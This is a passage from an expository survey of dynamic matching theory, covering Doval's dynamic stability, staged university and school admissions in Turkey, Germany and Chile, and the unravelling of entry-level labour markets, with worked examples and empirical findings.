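Economists had met the same problem in one-shot markets where people care about other people's matches as well as their own. Two people who leave their partners for each other can't tell whether they will gain until they know how everyone else will rematch. In 1996 Sasaki and Toda proposed that people object to a matching only if they would gain under every rearrangement they consider possible. To guarantee a stable matching for all preferences, they had to assume that everyone treats every rearrangement as possible, even absurd ones.

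Doval keeps Sasaki and Toda's rule but narrows the list of possibilities to the reasonable conjectures described earlier. In 2008, Isa Hafalir had narrowed the list for static markets by deriving people's beliefs from everyone's preferences. Hafalir called these beliefs sophisticated expectations and showed that they also guarantee a stable matching.

Kadam and Kotowski similarly assume that, in markets where people can revise their matches, two people considering leaving their partners expect the rest of the market to turn out badly for them.

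### Which beliefs guarantee a solution

Doval and Schenone have the analyst start by specifying which matchings each agent, at each date, thinks could follow if that agent stayed unmatched. They keep the rest of the definition of dynamic stability, and Doval's conditions on reasonable conjectures become one possible specification among many.

A solution exists whenever the specification of what waiting agents expect meets the consistency condition. This condition requires anyone whom the truncation procedure leaves unmatched today to have considered the resulting matching possible.

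The hopeful beliefs fail this test because, if Kuhn conjectures only that he will get Tucker, he refuses Shapley and the procedure gives him Nash, a match he had not considered possible. Under consistent beliefs, he would have allowed for Nash when he drew up his shortened list. He would then have refused Shapley only if he preferred even Nash tomorrow to Shapley today, so he and Shapley could not have blocked the result.

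Consistency is a sufficient condition. A particular market may have a solution under inconsistent beliefs, but there is no guarantee.

Doval and Schenone use the framework to define two new solution concepts, both consistent. One, continuation-value-respecting dynamic stability, is the tighter definition that changed the outcome when Kuhn was patient. An agent's continuation value is what he or she can secure by waiting. In a conjecture, the people who leave today must prefer their partners to their continuation values.

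This requirement makes no difference in the original market with Erdős and Tucker, because an impatient Kuhn would rather have Shapley today than risk getting Nash tomorrow. When Kuhn is patient, Doval's original definition allows two matchings, and the requirement rules out one of them.

| Today | Tomorrow | Single | Survives the tighter definition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős–Rényi, Gale–Shapley | Kuhn–Tucker | Nash | No |
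| Gale–Shapley | Erdős–Tucker, Kuhn–Nash | Rényi | Yes |

In the matching that remains, Erdős waits for Tucker, and Kuhn ends up with Nash. This is also the only stable matching of the pooled market, so removing one unreasonable fear restores the static theory's prediction.

The classic lone wolf and lattice theorems still fail in the market with a₁ and b₁, because both matchings there also meet the tighter definition. Agent a₁ fears that if she waits, b₁ will hire a₂ and she will do badly tomorrow. Once she has refused b₁, it can do no better than a₂, so b₁ and a₂ really would want to leave together.

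The other new concept, sophisticated dynamic stability, carries Hafalir's approach over to markets with arrivals. It too always has a solution.

### How far to trust the fears

We can work out how much pessimism each matching requires by supposing that people weigh the chances instead of considering only the worst case. With the values above, Erdős would accept Rényi only if he thought the chance of getting Rényi late, rather than Tucker, was at least one half. Kuhn would accept Shapley only if he thought his chance of ending up with Nash was at least two thirds. The same two-thirds threshold applies to a₁'s fear of b₃. Dynamic stability requires only that these outcomes be possible.

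People's fears about waiting don't have to agree with one another. In the pooled matching, Erdős accepts Rényi because he expects Kuhn to keep to the plan and leave with Shapley. Kuhn accepts Shapley because he fears that Erdős will abandon the plan and stay. Doval compares this to rationalizability, a game theory concept that requires each person's beliefs to be reasonable but not to match other people's. Both men leave today, so neither finds out what would have happened if he had stayed. People who wait in a dynamically stable matching don't have this disagreement, because they can all expect the matching to continue as planned.

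The rule is more reliable when we use it to exclude outcomes. If a matching fails even this test, someone would gain by waiting under every conjecture they could reasonably hold, or two people who are present together would rather be matched with each other.

Doval makes this argument using a matchmaker who recommends a matching in each period but can't force anyone to accept it. In one version, today's pairs can depend on who agrees to take part, so the matchmaker could warn Erdős that if he waits, Kuhn and Shapley will leave together. Doval proves that if the pairs who leave are always stable among themselves, people will follow the recommendations in every period only if the matching is dynamically stable. An organiser can therefore create the conjecture that discourages waiting by announcing what will happen to anyone who waits.

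People may not follow a recommendation even if it passes the test. In Doval's simpler version of the game, a single refusal cancels all of that day's recommended pairs. If Erdős refuses Rényi, everyone else who was going to follow the recommendation is still there tomorrow, and the only stable matching then pairs him with Tucker. He would refuse both of the dynamically stable matchings, so the matchmaker can't recommend a matching that everyone would accept. What Erdős can expect from waiting depends on the rules of the scheme as well as on everyone's preferences.

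### Employers and colleges with several places

So far everyone has had at most one partner, but hospitals and universities take many people, often in successive years. *Stability in repeated matching markets* (Liu, 2023) studies firms that stay in the market while a new generation of workers replaces the old one each period. What a firm gets later can depend on what it does now, which allows outcomes that would not be stable in a one-shot market. But some firms must still get the same payoff as in a static stable matching, no matter how patient they are.

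Final matches raise a more serious problem when colleges face quotas. *Dynamic Many-to-One Matching under Constraints* (He, 2025) studies a market where students and colleges arrive over time, and each college has a limited number of places and a quota for each type of student. It finds that a dynamically stable matching need not exist, even when everyone is patient and arrivals are known in advance. Under those conditions, stability would be easy to achieve in Doval's one-to-one market, because everyone could wait until the last period and match then.

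He proposes a "dynamically fair" matching instead. He proves that one always exists, even under more general upper limits on whom a college may admit. The proof builds on Yuichiro Kamada and Fuhito Kojima's theory of fair matching in one-shot markets. In their theory, a student has a valid complaint if she prefers a college that has admitted someone it ranks below her. She has no valid complaint about a place the college leaves empty, so a fair matching can waste places that students want.

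## University and school places assigned in stages

Authorities often assign places at schools and universities in stages. Private schools may admit pupils before public schools do, or the authority may first fill places that the law reserves for a particular group. Each stage is a spot matching that takes no account of the places still to come. A student who gets a place in one stage usually can't enter the next, and so loses the chance of a later place. Doval's theory of irreversible matches fits these systems well, and the rankings that students submit show how they respond to the stages.

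### Private schools first in Turkey

Turkey is the simplest case. From 2015, as Doval describes, pupils competed for private schools first. The pupil with the highest test score got her first choice, the next got his favourite among the remaining places, and so on down the scores, a procedure economists call serial dictatorship. Pupils without a private place then chose among the public schools in the same way.

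If schools rank pupils by score, each stage on its own gives a stable result, and no pupil can gain by lying. But suppose a pupil likes public school P best, then private school R, then public school Q. If she lists R in the first stage and gets it, she loses her chance of P. If she leaves R off her list and pupils with higher scores fill P, she ends up at Q. She faces the same gamble as Gale and Shapley's college applicants. One serial dictatorship covering both kinds of school would spare her this choice, because she would take the school she likes best among those still open when her turn came.

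Before 2015 the public schools went first, and pupils who already had a public place could still enter the private stage. Tommy Andersson and colleagues, whom Doval cites, report that the government had to add five more rounds, presumably because pupils who switched to private schools left their public places empty.

### Kuhn lists only Tucker

Umut Dur and Onur Kesten showed in 2019 that two stages can produce an unstable result, or give students a reason to lie, even if each stage uses a stable and strategy-proof procedure. Doval demonstrates the problem by modifying the earlier market with Erdős and Tucker. Rényi is removed, Erdős now arrives tomorrow, and Kuhn and Gale keep their values.

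| Agent | Arrives | Options, best first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kuhn | Today | Tucker tomorrow (5), Shapley today (3), Nash tomorrow (2), Shapley tomorrow (1.5) |
| Gale | Today | Shapley today (4), Shapley tomorrow (2), Tucker tomorrow (1.5) |
| Erdős | Tomorrow | Nash |
| Shapley | Today | Kuhn, Gale |
| Tucker | Tomorrow | Gale, Kuhn |
| Nash | Tomorrow | Kuhn, Erdős |

Suppose an organiser runs deferred acceptance today among the people present, and again tomorrow among those who remain and the new arrivals. If everyone reports their preferences honestly, Kuhn and Gale both want Shapley today, and Shapley takes Kuhn. Tomorrow Gale matches with Tucker, and Erdős matches with Nash. The matches are the same whichever side proposes.

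This outcome is also stable in the pooled market. Kuhn would rather have Tucker, but Tucker has his first choice, Gale. Gale would rather have Shapley, but Shapley has his first choice, Kuhn. Nash would rather have Kuhn, but Kuhn prefers Shapley today to Nash tomorrow. So no two people want to leave their partners for each other, even if people who never meet could make agreements.

Kuhn can still do better on his own by waiting. If he turns Shapley down, Gale is the only other person who could match today.

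| Who leaves today if Kuhn waits | Only stable matching tomorrow | Kuhn gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gale and Shapley | Kuhn–Tucker, Erdős–Nash | Tucker (5) |
| Nobody | Kuhn–Tucker, Gale–Shapley, Erdős–Nash | Tucker (5) |

Kuhn gets Tucker either way, so he has reason to refuse Shapley even if he is pessimistic. The honest outcome therefore fails Doval's test for dynamic stability, even though the test is lenient. Kuhn's refusal leaves Shapley free to match with Gale, who then no longer competes for Tucker. Checking for blocking pairs doesn't reveal this effect because it holds everyone else's match fixed while two people consider leaving.

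Kuhn can also get Tucker by taking part today and listing only Tucker. Since Tucker hasn't arrived, Kuhn stays unmatched today and gets Tucker, his first choice, tomorrow. In a one-shot market, no proposer can gain by lying about his preferences in deferred acceptance. Here Kuhn gains even when his side proposes in both periods, because his first list affects whether he can take part in the second matching.

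### Reasons to arrive late

If the organiser can't see who has arrived, Kuhn could also pretend that he isn't there yet. In the 2021 version of the theory, Doval considers an organiser who relies on people to report their own arrival and has a plan covering every possible sequence of reports. Suppose the plan leaves no blocking pair among people present together and gives nobody an unacceptable partner, but some new arrival would gain by waiting under every reasonable conjecture. Doval proves that somebody then has a reason to report late.

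With two periods, the proof follows almost directly from the definition of dynamic stability. If Kuhn hides today, the organiser matches the others as if he didn't exist, and includes him tomorrow. The resulting matching is one Kuhn could reasonably expect if he waited. He prefers all such matchings to the match the plan gives him, so he prefers this one too.

The proof is harder for longer markets, because the organiser's plan for later periods may also fail the test, and hiding could then leave someone worse off than under any reasonable conjecture. Doval avoids this problem by considering the last date at which the plan fails. From the next period on, the plan is dynamically stable, so the two-period argument applies. The proof also assumes that every sequence of arrivals is possible and that its probability depends only on who has arrived by the end, not on the order in which they came.

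The converse doesn't hold. As with the matchmaker's recommendations, people may still want to wait under a dynamically stable plan, depending on what the organiser would do without them.

In a two-period market, an organiser can remove one side's reason to wait by pooling the market and running deferred acceptance with that side proposing. In the example, Kuhn proposes to Tucker, Gale to Shapley and Erdős to Nash, and everyone accepts. Kuhn gets Tucker without acting strategically, and the matching is dynamically stable. If the other side proposes, Shapley and Nash both propose to Kuhn, and Tucker proposes to Gale. Kuhn keeps Shapley and Nash then proposes to Erdős, which produces the matching Kuhn wanted to avoid.

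To prove that proposers have no reason to wait, Doval reruns the procedure as if a proposer who is present today had arrived tomorrow. The result is one of the proposer's reasonable conjectures, so it is enough to show that this result is no better for the proposer than not waiting. Pretending to be late only makes matches with today's partners less attractive, both to the proposer and to those partners. The lemma that proves a proposer can't gain by lying in a one-shot market also rules out a gain here.

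Doval's proof of this solution covers only two periods, and people on the receiving side may still want to wait. The solution also requires the organiser to know today how tomorrow's arrivals rank everyone, and to hold places for people who won't match until tomorrow. Merging two school systems may be feasible if they just publish their results at different times, but it is much harder if some of the pupils haven't moved to the city yet.

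### What happens if everyone plans ahead

If the organiser keeps running separate stages, people may correct the results themselves by adjusting their lists. Doval studies a game in which everyone sees who has already matched, and those still unmatched submit a new list in each period. A stable procedure then matches them by these lists, and the matched pairs leave. In one version of the game, proposers choose their lists strategically while the other side is honest. In the other, both sides are strategic, and no two people who are present together can gain by changing their lists jointly.

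In the second version, every equilibrium in which people don't randomise leads to a dynamically stable matching. The first version gives the same result, except that only the proposers have to pass the waiting test, since the receivers can't choose when to take part. It doesn't matter which stable procedure the organiser uses in each period. The proof works backwards from the last period.

1. In the last period there is nothing left to wait for, so the result must be stable in the ordinary sense.
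2. In any earlier period, a person can submit an empty list and stay unmatched. By the previous step, the matching from tomorrow onwards will then be dynamically stable.
3. Nobody needs a cleverer lie than a truncation. Everyone else's list therefore keeps its true order, and no two people who leave today with partners would rather have left with each other.
4. The result of submitting an empty list is therefore always a reasonable conjecture. If someone preferred all their reasonable conjectures to the equilibrium outcome, they would submit an empty list, and it wouldn't be an equilibrium.

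This also gives Doval's conditions on conjectures a better justification than plausibility, because they describe what a person can bring about by submitting a blank list while the others stick to their strategies.

In the example, Kuhn gets Tucker in the only equilibrium outcome. But to get Tucker, Kuhn has to leave Shapley off his list, and he needs a good idea of tomorrow's market to know that he should. An honest proposer in a one-shot market needs to know only his own tastes. Students who can't predict the later market, or who follow the usual advice to rank schools honestly, can end up worse off than students who can predict it and rank strategically.

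Doval's theorem implies that an outcome can't persist once people understand the game unless it is dynamically stable. Doval doesn't show that an equilibrium without randomisation always exists, or that a given series of stages can produce every dynamically stable matching.

### Germany's quotas for medical students

German university admissions offer a real example of such a game. Braun, Dwenger and Kübler (2010), in *Telling the Truth May Not Pay Off*, studied admissions to medicine and five related subjects for the winter term of 2006/07. A national clearinghouse filled three quotas in turn.

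| Stage | Who competed | Share of places | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Applicants with the best school grades | About 20% | Boston mechanism |
| 2 | Applicants who had waited longest since leaving school | About 20% | Boston mechanism |
| 3 | Everyone without a place, ranked by the universities | About 60% | Deferred acceptance, universities proposing |

The Boston mechanism, named after the city's old school admissions system, fills as many first choices as possible, then second choices, and so on. Each admission is final immediately, unlike in deferred acceptance, so an applicant can lose a place at her second-choice university to someone with worse grades who ranked it first.

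Applicants could submit a different ranking for each stage, listing up to six universities for the first and third. They submitted all their rankings before the first stage began. Anyone who got a place in one stage took no part in the next.

*An analysis of the German university admissions system* (Westkamp, 2012) explains the incentives with a simplified version of the system that leaves out the waiting-time quota. Three universities each have two places, one per stage. The three applicants with the best grades, a₁, a₂ and a₃ in that order, can compete in the first stage. In the second stage, u₁ and u₃ both rank the applicants a₁, a₄, a₅, a₂, a₆, a₃, and u₂ ranks them a₁, a₆, a₂, a₃, a₅, a₄.

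| Applicant | True ranking | If all are honest | Better equilibrium | Worse equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | u₁ | u₁ | u₁ |
| a₂ | u₁, u₃, u₂ | u₂ | u₁ | u₃ |
| a₃ | u₃, u₂, u₁ | u₃ | u₃ | u₂ |
| a₄ | u₂, u₁, u₃ | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ |
| a₅ | u₂, u₃, u₁ | u₃ | u₂ | u₃ |
| a₆ | u₃, u₂, u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₂ |

If a₂ reports her preferences truthfully, she ends up with u₂, her last choice, although she has the second-best grades. She loses u₁ to a₁ in the first stage, and a₃ has already taken u₃. If she ranked u₃ first, she would be sure to get it. She could do even better by listing only u₁ in both stages. The first-stage place at u₂ would then stay empty and move to the second stage. Her refusal of u₂ there would lead to new offers until a₄ gave up u₁ for u₂, and u₁ would then offer her the place.

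This is risky, however, because if a₆ ranked u₂ above u₃, a₄ would keep u₁ and the same two lists would leave a₂ without a place. In one of the two equilibria, the applicants with the best grades hold out for their favourites, and all six people get their first choice. In the other, a₂ takes the safe place at u₃, and everyone except a₁ gets their second choice.

Doval's theorem doesn't strictly cover the German system, because the Boston mechanism isn't stable and applicants couldn't revise their lists between stages. But Westkamp proves a similar result for that system. If applicants know one another's preferences and the universities' criteria, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that are stable given the separate quotas. Strategic behaviour can therefore make the outcome stable, but, as the example shows, that outcome may leave almost everyone worse off than necessary.

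Even if deferred acceptance replaced the Boston mechanism in the first stage, applicants with top grades would still have a reason to misreport their preferences by keeping their lists short. Westkamp proposes merging the stages. Each applicant submits one ranking, and the applicants propose to universities. Whenever a university compares its applicants, it first fills the reserved places with those who have the best grades, then fills the rest by its own criteria. It can still replace anyone later, so an applicant with top grades can claim a reserved place at any point. No group of applicants can gain by lying, and no applicant does worse than in any equilibrium of the staged system. In the example, all six get their first choice.

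The same approach works for other quotas that meet two conditions. If a group leaves more places empty, the groups considered after it must not get fewer places. If a group takes one more place, the later groups must not lose more than one in total.

### What German applicants did

Braun and colleagues had the university lists submitted by all 65,254 applicants who had finished school in Germany. They concentrated on the 3,274 whose grades were good enough for the first stage. These applicants had reason to list only universities they really wanted, since most could expect a good place in the third stage. The 6,024 selected for the waiting-time quota had no such reason, because their grades were usually too poor for the third stage.

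| Universities listed | Best-grade quota | Waiting-time quota |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 26% | 17% |
| Two to five | 38% | 21% |
| Six | 36% | 62% |

The two groups may differ in other ways. For example, people who have waited for years may be more tied to one town, which would also shorten their lists. Comparing the same people's lists across two stages is more convincing. Among applicants selected for the best-grade quota, the share who listed only one university was more than ten percentage points higher in the first stage than in the third. The true gap may be larger, because the third-stage data leave out universities that had already rejected the applicant in a preliminary selection.

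Applicants with better grades also tended to submit shorter lists. In Germany 1.0 is the best possible grade. Among applicants with grades from 1.0 to 1.2, 60 per cent listed fewer than six universities in the first stage. The share fell to 50 per cent for grades from 1.3 to 1.5, and to 32 per cent for grades from 1.9 to 2.1. It rose to 39 per cent for grades of 2.2 or worse, but few of these applicants had any chance in this stage, so they had little reason to fill in the list carefully.

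Holding out for a later stage usually worked. Of the applicants selected for the best-grade quota, 933 got no place in the first stage. By the end, 99 per cent of these 933 had a place, and most got their first choice. They may have been the applicants who judged their chances best, so this doesn't mean that everyone with top grades could have safely done the same.

Their short lists also affected other applicants. About 28 per cent of the places in the best-grade quota stayed empty, and in 2006/07 these went to the waiting-time quota. By holding out, the strongest applicants therefore helped those with weak grades and hurt those with good but not excellent grades. From 2007 the clearinghouse moved the empty places to the third stage instead.

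More than a third of the selected applicants still listed six universities. Some may have liked all six about equally or wanted to be safe, but others probably didn't see the risk. In its 2006/07 brochure, the clearinghouse warned that universities gave priority to applicants who ranked them first, but didn't mention keeping the first list short. That advice was on the official website by the time Westkamp wrote.

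Braun and colleagues simulated alternatives to the staged system to estimate its effect on students. They found that a different procedure could give about 20 per cent of the excellent students a better place while harming relatively few others. Simply abolishing the best-grade quota and letting universities fill those places themselves would have helped the students the quota was meant to reward. The simulations make the simplifying assumption that universities rank applicants by school grades alone, though the law did require grades to be the main criterion.

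The evidence on truncation comes from quota rules that Germany has since changed. The Federal Constitutional Court found parts of the system unconstitutional in 2017, and Germany abolished the waiting-time quota in 2020. The best-grade quota rose to 30 per cent, a new 10 per cent quota was reserved for applicants who showed aptitude in ways other than school grades, and the universities' own share stayed at 60 per cent.

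### After the main match in Chile and New York

Even a system with one main match can end up with a second stage if people turn down their places. Chile has a central match for university places, but some universities don't take part in it. When a student leaves the match for one of these, another student may want the freed place but hear about it too late. Adam Kapor, Mohit Karnani and Christopher Neilson studied what happened when eight more universities joined the match in 2012, raising the number of places in it by about 40 per cent. More students graduated on time. Putting more options into one stage seems to have helped even students who would have had a place anyway, because fewer of them later had a reason to move.

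In Chile's school system, families' original rankings stayed in force during a waiting-list stage after the main match of 2024, Aguiar and Hong (2026) report in *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching*. Of the 117,409 applicants carried into this stage, 9,502 (about 8 per cent) accepted a school they had ranked above their first result, or accepted a place after initially getting none. Unlike Turkish pupils after 2015, Chilean children who had a place could still move up without taking the risk of refusing it first. The figures show that many old applications become useful again once places open up, though not how many applicants would have moved under another system.

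Keeping the original rankings works less well if families change their minds. Yusuke Narita studied New York families who applied again after the city's main high school match and found that many had changed their choices as they learned more about the schools. Reusing the first ranking will miss such changes, but asking for a new one gives families another chance to act strategically.

### Reading submitted rankings

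Economists often use submitted rankings to estimate what families want, such as how far they would travel for a better school. This seems reasonable in a one-shot match where the students propose, because ranking schools truthfully can't hurt a student, although researchers have found that some applicants misreport even then. In a staged system, a student may leave a school they like off their list because they hope to get a better one later. Doval therefore warns against treating reported rankings as true preferences, even if each stage uses a strategy-proof procedure.

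If students only truncate their lists, the order of the schools they list is still informative. But Doval's argument that truncation is enough assumes that lists can be any length. New York limited how many schools families could list, and Doval notes that this explains why Narita found other kinds of misreporting there. A family with a limited list may leave out a favourite school it is unlikely to get and list a safer one instead.

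The German rules also distorted the order in which applicants ranked universities. In the waiting-time quota, people who lived with their parents had priority at the nearest university. Among those selected for that quota, 65 per cent ranked the nearest university first, compared with 50 per cent of those selected for the best-grade quota. Part of the gap may reflect real differences between the groups, though the gap remained when Braun and colleagues controlled for characteristics linked to mobility. A researcher who treated the waiting-time lists as true preferences would probably overestimate how much these students wanted to stay near home.

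Lists from the last stage are usually the best guide to applicants' preferences, because applicants have no later stage to wait for. Braun and colleagues therefore used the third-stage lists, adding an applicant's first choice from the first stage if it was missing. When universities propose, students can sometimes gain by truncating their lists, but not if all universities rank applicants in the same order, because there is then only one stable matching. German universities came close to ranking applicants identically, since they all relied heavily on grades. The third-stage lists were still an imperfect guide because some universities considered only applicants who had ranked them near the top.

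Differences between an applicant's lists from different stages can also reveal strategic behaviour. German applicants submitted all their rankings at once, so a change of mind between stages can't explain the differences. In New York, however, months could pass between applications, so a different second ranking may mean only that a family had visited more schools.

Instead of using submitted rankings, researchers can infer preferences from who ends up where by assuming that the outcome is stable, but this too can mislead if they study each stage separately. In Doval's example, Gale leaves with Shapley today while Kuhn stays unmatched. An observer who assumes that today's matching is stable would conclude that Kuhn finds Shapley unacceptable or that Shapley prefers Gale. Both conclusions are false. An observer who assumes dynamic stability instead could conclude only that if Shapley prefers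 Kuhn, then Kuhn prefers what he gets by waiting. This inference is safer, but the observer learns much less about what Kuhn wants.

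## Entry-level job markets that hire ever earlier

In many markets for first jobs, strong candidates and employers sign contracts months or years before the job starts, whereas strong applicants in German university admissions did well by waiting for a later stage. When these early contracts are signed, some of the people the two sides might have preferred are not yet looking. Economists call the drift towards ever earlier contracts unravelling. Pairs who sign early leave the market for good, so by the official hiring date the stable matching of everyone who eventually arrives may no longer be possible.

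### How early the offers came

*Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) collects the histories of several dozen such markets. American hospitals began moving their hiring of interns earlier around 1900, and by 1944 they were hiring two years ahead. In Japan, companies rushed to recruit from elite universities, a practice whose popular name means "harvesting rice while it is still green".

Federal judges hire new law graduates as clerks at a non-negotiable salary. In the 1950s, judges chose their clerks as the students graduated. By about 1990, they were choosing students halfway through their second of three years of law school, and some made offers in January. Even a judge who opposed reform agreed that it would be better to see all of a student's grades first.

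For 1990, most of the federal circuits agreed to make no clerkship offers before noon on 1 May. A few judges called early, which set off a flurry of other calls. In the District of Columbia, nearly all the hiring was over by 12:15. Of 65 appeals judges who answered a survey question, 52 said that some applicants they had wanted to interview had a clerkship before the deadline. The judges set no date for 1991. In *Rigidity of Transfers and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, Du and Livne (2016) count six failed attempts to coordinate hiring between 1978 and 1998, and another that lasted from 2004 to 2013. In between, some offers came almost two years ahead.

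Gastroenterology, the treatment of digestive diseases, had a clearinghouse from 1986 until it collapsed in the late 1990s. Niederle and Roth found in *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Market* that for posts starting in 2005, programmes interviewed about 20 months ahead and made offers soon afterwards. By the time 80 per cent of programmes had begun interviewing, more than half had finished, so a doctor with an early offer could not compare it with many others.

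Early hiring seems to have changed who worked where. Niederle and Roth (2003), in *Unraveling Reduces Mobility in a Labor Market*, followed 9,180 doctors from their general training into gastroenterology. The share who moved to a different hospital was about 8 percentage points higher in the clearinghouse years than before, and fell by about 7 points after the clearinghouse collapsed. The same doctors' mobility had not fallen in this way when they left medical school, so the later group was not simply less willing to move. The data cover only three years after the collapse and don't show which hospitals the doctors would have preferred.

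### A pair who gain by signing today

An example adapted from Du and Livne shows why a worker and a firm might sign early even if a stable matching is certain to follow. Every worker and firm has a quality between 0 and 10, and everyone prefers a higher-quality partner. One worker and one firm, both of quality 6, are present today. Another worker and firm will arrive tomorrow, each equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 10. Nobody minds waiting.

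If all four are present tomorrow, the only stable matching pairs the better worker with the better firm and the other two with each other.

| Tomorrow's arrivals | Chance | Quality of her firm, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both better than 6, or both worse | 52% | 6 |
| Better worker, worse firm | 24% | 3 |
| Worse worker, better firm | 24% | 8 |

If she waits, she gets a firm of quality 5.76 on average. Today's firm faces the same odds with the roles reversed, so it also expects 5.76. Each has quality 6, so both prefer to match today.

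The employer and the candidate never form a blocking pair once the newcomers arrive, because if waiting has left one of them worse off, it has left the other better off and unwilling to return to the original match. But before the arrivals, neither knows which of them will gain, so both want to sign early. In Doval's basic model everyone foresees the arrivals, so at most one of the two would want to sign early.

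When today's pair sign instead of waiting, the newcomers lose more than the pair gain. If each pair's output is the product of its members' qualities and is split equally, the four people produce 61 on average when today's pair sign and 63.88 when they wait.

Du and Livne calculate that about 9.7 per cent of randomly drawn pairs would sign early in this small market. A worker and a firm that both had quality 4 would wait, because they would have more room to rise than to fall. If their qualities were far apart, the higher-quality one would wait, expecting to find a better partner tomorrow.

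### Early contracts as insurance

The pair in the example don't dislike risk, but people who dislike it have another reason to sign early. Li and Rosen (1998), in *Unraveling in Matching Markets*, analyse this reason in a two-period market where nobody knows in the first period which workers, or how many, will be productive in the second. Bos and Ranger (2016), in *Risk and Unraveling in Labor Markets*, explain that in this market, whichever side is scarce in the second period takes the whole output of each match. An early contract lets a worker and a firm agree on how to share the output before they know which side will be scarce.

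Suppose a firm and a productive worker produce 100 together, while an unproductive worker produces nothing. Tomorrow productive workers are equally likely to be scarce or plentiful. A promising worker has a 90 per cent chance of being productive, so by waiting she has a 45 per cent chance of earning 100. A firm that waits has a 50 per cent chance of earning 100. If they sign today and agree to split the output equally, each has a 90 per cent chance of earning 50.

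The worker's average earnings stay at 45, and the firm's fall from 50 to 45. Both may still prefer the contract because it makes extreme results less likely. For example, if utility is the square root of earnings, signing raises expected utility from 4.5 to 6.4 for the worker and from 5 to 6.4 for the firm.

A worker with only a 50 per cent chance of being productive can't get such a contract. Even if she let the firm keep everything, it would have only a 50 per cent chance of getting 100, and it can get the same chance by waiting. In Li and Rosen's model, too, the promising workers sign early and the others wait.

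This insurance may leave a firm stuck with an unproductive worker while a productive one has no job. Li and Rosen find that early contracts are more likely if there are few applicants, if few of them are promising, or if the applicants differ a lot. A ban on early contracts would hurt firms and help the less promising applicants. The working-paper version, *Unraveling in Assignment Markets* (1996), describes what happens if firms can buy their way out of contracts that turn out badly. The buyouts prevent workers from being misplaced in the final assignment, but firms still sign the promising ones early.

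Li and Suen (2003) point out in *Self-fulfilling Early Contracting Rush* that early contracts can also give more people a reason to contract early, because they change the balance of supply and demand among those who wait.

Sharing output in this way requires negotiable pay, so it can't explain why judges hire early. Judges could still want to insure themselves against ending up with a poor clerk, but *The (Non)-Existence of Stable Mechanisms in Incomplete Information Environments* (2015) shows that early contracting can happen without an insurance motive, and that rankings alone are enough to identify some opportunities for it.

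### Competitors who have not arrived yet

Du and Livne study the fear of newcomers in larger markets. Today there are n workers and n firms, who can see one another's quality. Tomorrow k more of each arrive, and those already present know only the distribution of the newcomers' qualities. Everyone wants the best partner available and cares only about their average payoff. Early matches are final, signing early costs nothing, and a fixed rule determines what each partner gets from a match. Tomorrow a stable matching pairs the best remaining worker with the best remaining firm, the second best with the second best, and so on.

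Du and Livne prove that if everyone else plans to wait, then as n grows and k stays fixed, on average at least a quarter of the people present today would gain by signing early. A few newcomers can move a worker only slightly up or down the ranking, with about equal chances. She wants to sign with the firm of her own rank if the firms just below it are further from it in quality than the firms just above. This is true about half the time, and a similar condition holds for the firm about half the time, so both want to sign in about a quarter of cases.

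The theorem gives the number of people who would gain, but not how much they would gain. If qualities lie in a fixed range, the firms ranked just above and below a worker's own become almost identical to it in quality as the market grows, so even a small disadvantage to signing early would deter most of these pairs. Real employers face such a disadvantage because they hire before seeing all of a candidate's results.

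The market may not settle on a stable division between pairs that sign early and those who wait. For example, we can add a worker and a firm, both of quality 4, to today's market, with one worker and one firm still to arrive. The table shows the average quality of partner that each worker or firm gets by waiting.

| Today's pair | If the other pair wait | If the other pair have signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
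| Quality 6 | 6.08, so they wait | 5.76, so they sign |
| Quality 4 | 3.92, so they sign | 4.24, so they wait |

The stronger pair want the weaker pair to wait with them, because then the worst partner they can get has quality 4. The weaker pair want the stronger pair to leave the market, because otherwise they can't get a partner of quality higher than 6. Whatever the two pairs plan, one pair would rather do something else. Matching someone of quality 6 with someone of quality 4 today doesn't help either.

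Du and Livne call a plan "sequentially stable" if no two people who wait would both rather sign with each other, and nobody who signs would rather wait. They prove that with one worker and one firm still to come, the chance that any such plan exists falls to zero as the market grows. In simulations, it was 32 per cent with 20 people on each side. With 11 people on each side and 11 more still to come on each, it was about 84 per cent.

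Doval's proof that a dynamically stable matching always exists doesn't contradict this result, because Du and Livne's agents expect everyone else to keep to the plan. The same belief is why the market with Erdős and Kuhn had no solution.

If partners can negotiate pay tomorrow, no worker and firm can both gain by signing today. A worker who ends up with a poor firm can demand a larger share of what they produce, and a firm that gets a better worker has to pay her more. Whoever arrives, a stable outcome with negotiable pay gives today's worker and firm at least as much in total as the two could produce together, so it also does so on average. But if they can negotiate pay only in early contracts, the problem gets worse. About half of the pairs of equal rank then want to sign early, because the partner who is keen to sign can pay the other to agree.

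Large American law firms seem to be a counterexample. In *Marketplace Institutions Related to the Timing of Transactions*, Roth lists them among markets that unravelled and concludes that competitive prices don't prevent unravelling. According to Roth and Xing, the largest Wall Street firms raised starting salaries by 58 per cent in 1968. Yet by the mid-1980s some firms were offering summer jobs, their main way of recruiting, to people who hadn't started law school. However, Du and Livne's remedy requires pay to differ between pairs, and in 1990 the middle half of starting salaries at the largest New York firms fell within a $1,000 range. The firms may have competed over pay without negotiating it with each graduate.

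### Two clearinghouse rules in the laboratory

Employers may also hire early because they can make only a few offers before the good candidates are gone. In *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (2000), Kagel and Roth created this kind of congestion in a laboratory experiment and tested whether a clearinghouse could relieve it.

Each market had six firms and six workers, half of them "high" and half "low". A high partner was worth about $15 and a low one about $5, with small differences that gave everyone a strict ranking. Every stable matching therefore paired highs with highs and lows with lows. The market had three periods, and matching cost each partner $2 in the first, $1 in the second and nothing in the third. A firm could make only one offer per period, so if everybody waited for the third, several firms might choose the same worker and all but one of them would go unmatched.

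After ten of these markets, a clearinghouse ran the third period in the next 15. It used deferred acceptance in three sessions and, in the other three, the rule that had failed in Newcastle, which first matches the pairs whose rankings of each other have the lowest product. Participants got the same instructions under both rules. The table shows the average total cost of early matching per market.

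| Clearinghouse rule | Last five markets without it | Last five markets with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred acceptance | $8.14 | $1.74 |
| Newcastle | $7.34 | $6.14 |

A pair who match one period early lose $2 together. By the end, early matching cost less than $2 per market under deferred acceptance and about $6 under the Newcastle rule.

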